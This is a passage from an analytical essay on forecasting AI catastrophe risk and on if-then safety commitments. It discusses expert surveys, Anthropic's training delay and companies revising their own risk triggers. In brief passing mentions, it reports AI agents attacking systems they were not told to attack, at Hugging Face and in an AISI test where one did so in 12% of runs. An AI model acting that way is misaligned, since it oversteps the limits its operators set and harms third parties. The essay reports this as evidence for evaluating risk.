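On these figures, the precautions would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added. The questions are well made because they specify a date and a number of deaths, and fix what AI can do before introducing the precautions. Fixing AI's abilities first removes much of the bias in the example of the 100 models. Some bias may remain, because a government might make DNA checks compulsory after a narrow escape, and an expert could take the law as a sign that things had gone badly. The experts also judged the precautions as a package, so the 0.4% doesn't show how much the safeguards on AI would contribute on their own.

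Such epidemics are too rare for a single year to test these forecasts. The study's capability forecasts were much easier to check, and many were wrong. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025.

That result also offers a rough check on a conditional forecast. The median expert had said that the yearly risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Later in 2025, after o3 had matched it, Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group, who put the risk in 2028 at 0.3%. Their question was also broader, since it counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but cost $1 trillion. Some developers had added safeguards by then, and the two groups may simply have disagreed. But a fivefold gap is large, and the original experts may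 have expected a model that matched the top team to be far more useful in a laboratory than o3 was. Asking them again would help to explain the gap.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is far broader but less precise. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, first assuming that organisations and governments added no new precautions and then assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". On average, the experts rated every risk less severe under the second assumption, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale.

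It is hard to say how much safety half a point represents, because the fourth level of the scale alone runs up to a million deaths. The experts' probabilities are more informative. They put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% without new precautions and about 12% with them. But Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Going by Anthropic's estimate of the current cost of cybercrime, a rise of about a fifth in one year would meet the $100 billion threshold. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold as high as 800 million deaths estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of the difference probably comes from how catastrophe was defined.

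Saeri and colleagues kept their description of the precautions short because they thought details such as a share of national income would mislead people. They accept that the experts may have had different policies in mind. This makes the forecasts hard to score even in 2030, because people could disagree about which of the two scenarios came true.

The AI Futures Project's recent estimate is far more exact. On 30 November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The next day Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, according to the group's model, this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thought was slightly too low. The delay is so short partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Anthropic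 is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop better ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this wait throughout a period of very rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

The group estimates the effect of a precaution by comparing simulated futures that differ only in that precaution. This avoids the bias that affects conditional forecasts, but no later event can confirm the estimates. Dangerous capabilities will arrive on at most one date, and nobody can predict that date to within three days. Critics can test only the model's assumptions, such as how much AI speeds up research. The estimate also doesn't measure whether the delay achieved its purpose, which Anthropic said was to improve security and alignment. To let outsiders judge that, Anthropic would have to list the improvements it expected to finish by January.

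### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who later joined Anthropic, argued for if-then commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In his main example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer must keep customers from easily getting that help. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections and OpenAI's High and Critical levels work similarly.

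Such a commitment contains a warning with a stated trigger, which is the ability that the developer has said would be dangerous. Testers can still measure that ability after the safeguards are in place, so the warning can be tested even if it is acted on. Sceptics can also sign up without conceding anything, because someone who is sure that no model will soon be able to guide a novice through making a weapon should not expect to have to act on the promise soon.

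Most commitments of this kind give no probability of harm, so they help more with Andreessen's question about the danger zone than with his question about what would falsify the fear. Many of the triggers are also vague. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic might extend its training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which gives a date but no measure of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders cannot tell whether that condition has been met, and Amodei could sincerely keep that belief through almost any run of bad news.

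Amodei also wants the law to stop companies from training or deploying models that pass "certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Lifland doubts that anyone can apply such a rule without disputed judgement calls, because so little is known about measuring these risks, but he still wants governments to have the power. His group has more confidence in limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector could measure computing power, but it is a cruder guide to danger than a test of what a model can do.

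The most serious objection is that companies write these triggers themselves and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it no longer tracked persuasion among its most serious risks. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A company is most tempted to loosen a trigger when one of its models is about to set it off.

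Some changes to triggers are improvements, though. The early thresholds were partly guesses, and written biology tests have since proved a poor guide to how much a model helps beginners in a laboratory. A company that could never revise its triggers would have to keep even the bad ones. It could answer most of the objection to changing them by announcing each change before it tests the next model, and by publishing that model's results against both the old trigger and the new one. Outsiders could then count how often a change loosened a trigger that the next model would have set off. If eight changes out of ten did, they would have good reason to stop relying on the company's promises.

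### What critics should put in writing

People who call a warning overblown are also making a forecast, often one as vague as the warning. Andreessen writes in his essay that AI "will not destroy the world", but he gives no date and doesn't say what would change his mind. One of his reasons is that AI has no goals of its own. This could be read as a prediction that AI agents won't attack systems nobody told them to attack, but OpenAI's agents made such an attack at Hugging Face in July 2026. Andreessen might well reject that reading of his argument, in which case he could offer a better one.

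Barnett and colleagues come closer to a testable claim. They expect AI to pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, and think developers will notice and correct problems at each stage, as they have from GPT-1 to GPT-5. They could predict, for instance, that a year after companies report faults in 2026, at least 80% of those faults will be less than half as common on tests the developers haven't seen. The early evidence is mixed. In the test OpenAI built after the break-in, Astra never attacked the forbidden target, but when AISI changed the situation, it attacked outside targets in 12% of runs.

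One reader of their essay offers bets of up to $10,000 against AI arriving soon or having the effects people expect. Both sides of a bet must agree on a date and on who decides the result. Nobody could collect on a bet won through human extinction, so the sceptic would have to pay at the start and get back a larger sum if humanity survived.

A critic of the cyberattack warning could fill in the same table as the warner. The critic's 5% in both branches implies that withholding the model makes no difference, so attacks should stay below 1,200 even after anyone can download a model that passes the exploit test. If such a model comes out, the critic scores 0.9025 for the year if the agency then records 1,300 attacks and 0.0025 if it records 1,000. The warner, who said 50%, scores 0.25 in both cases.
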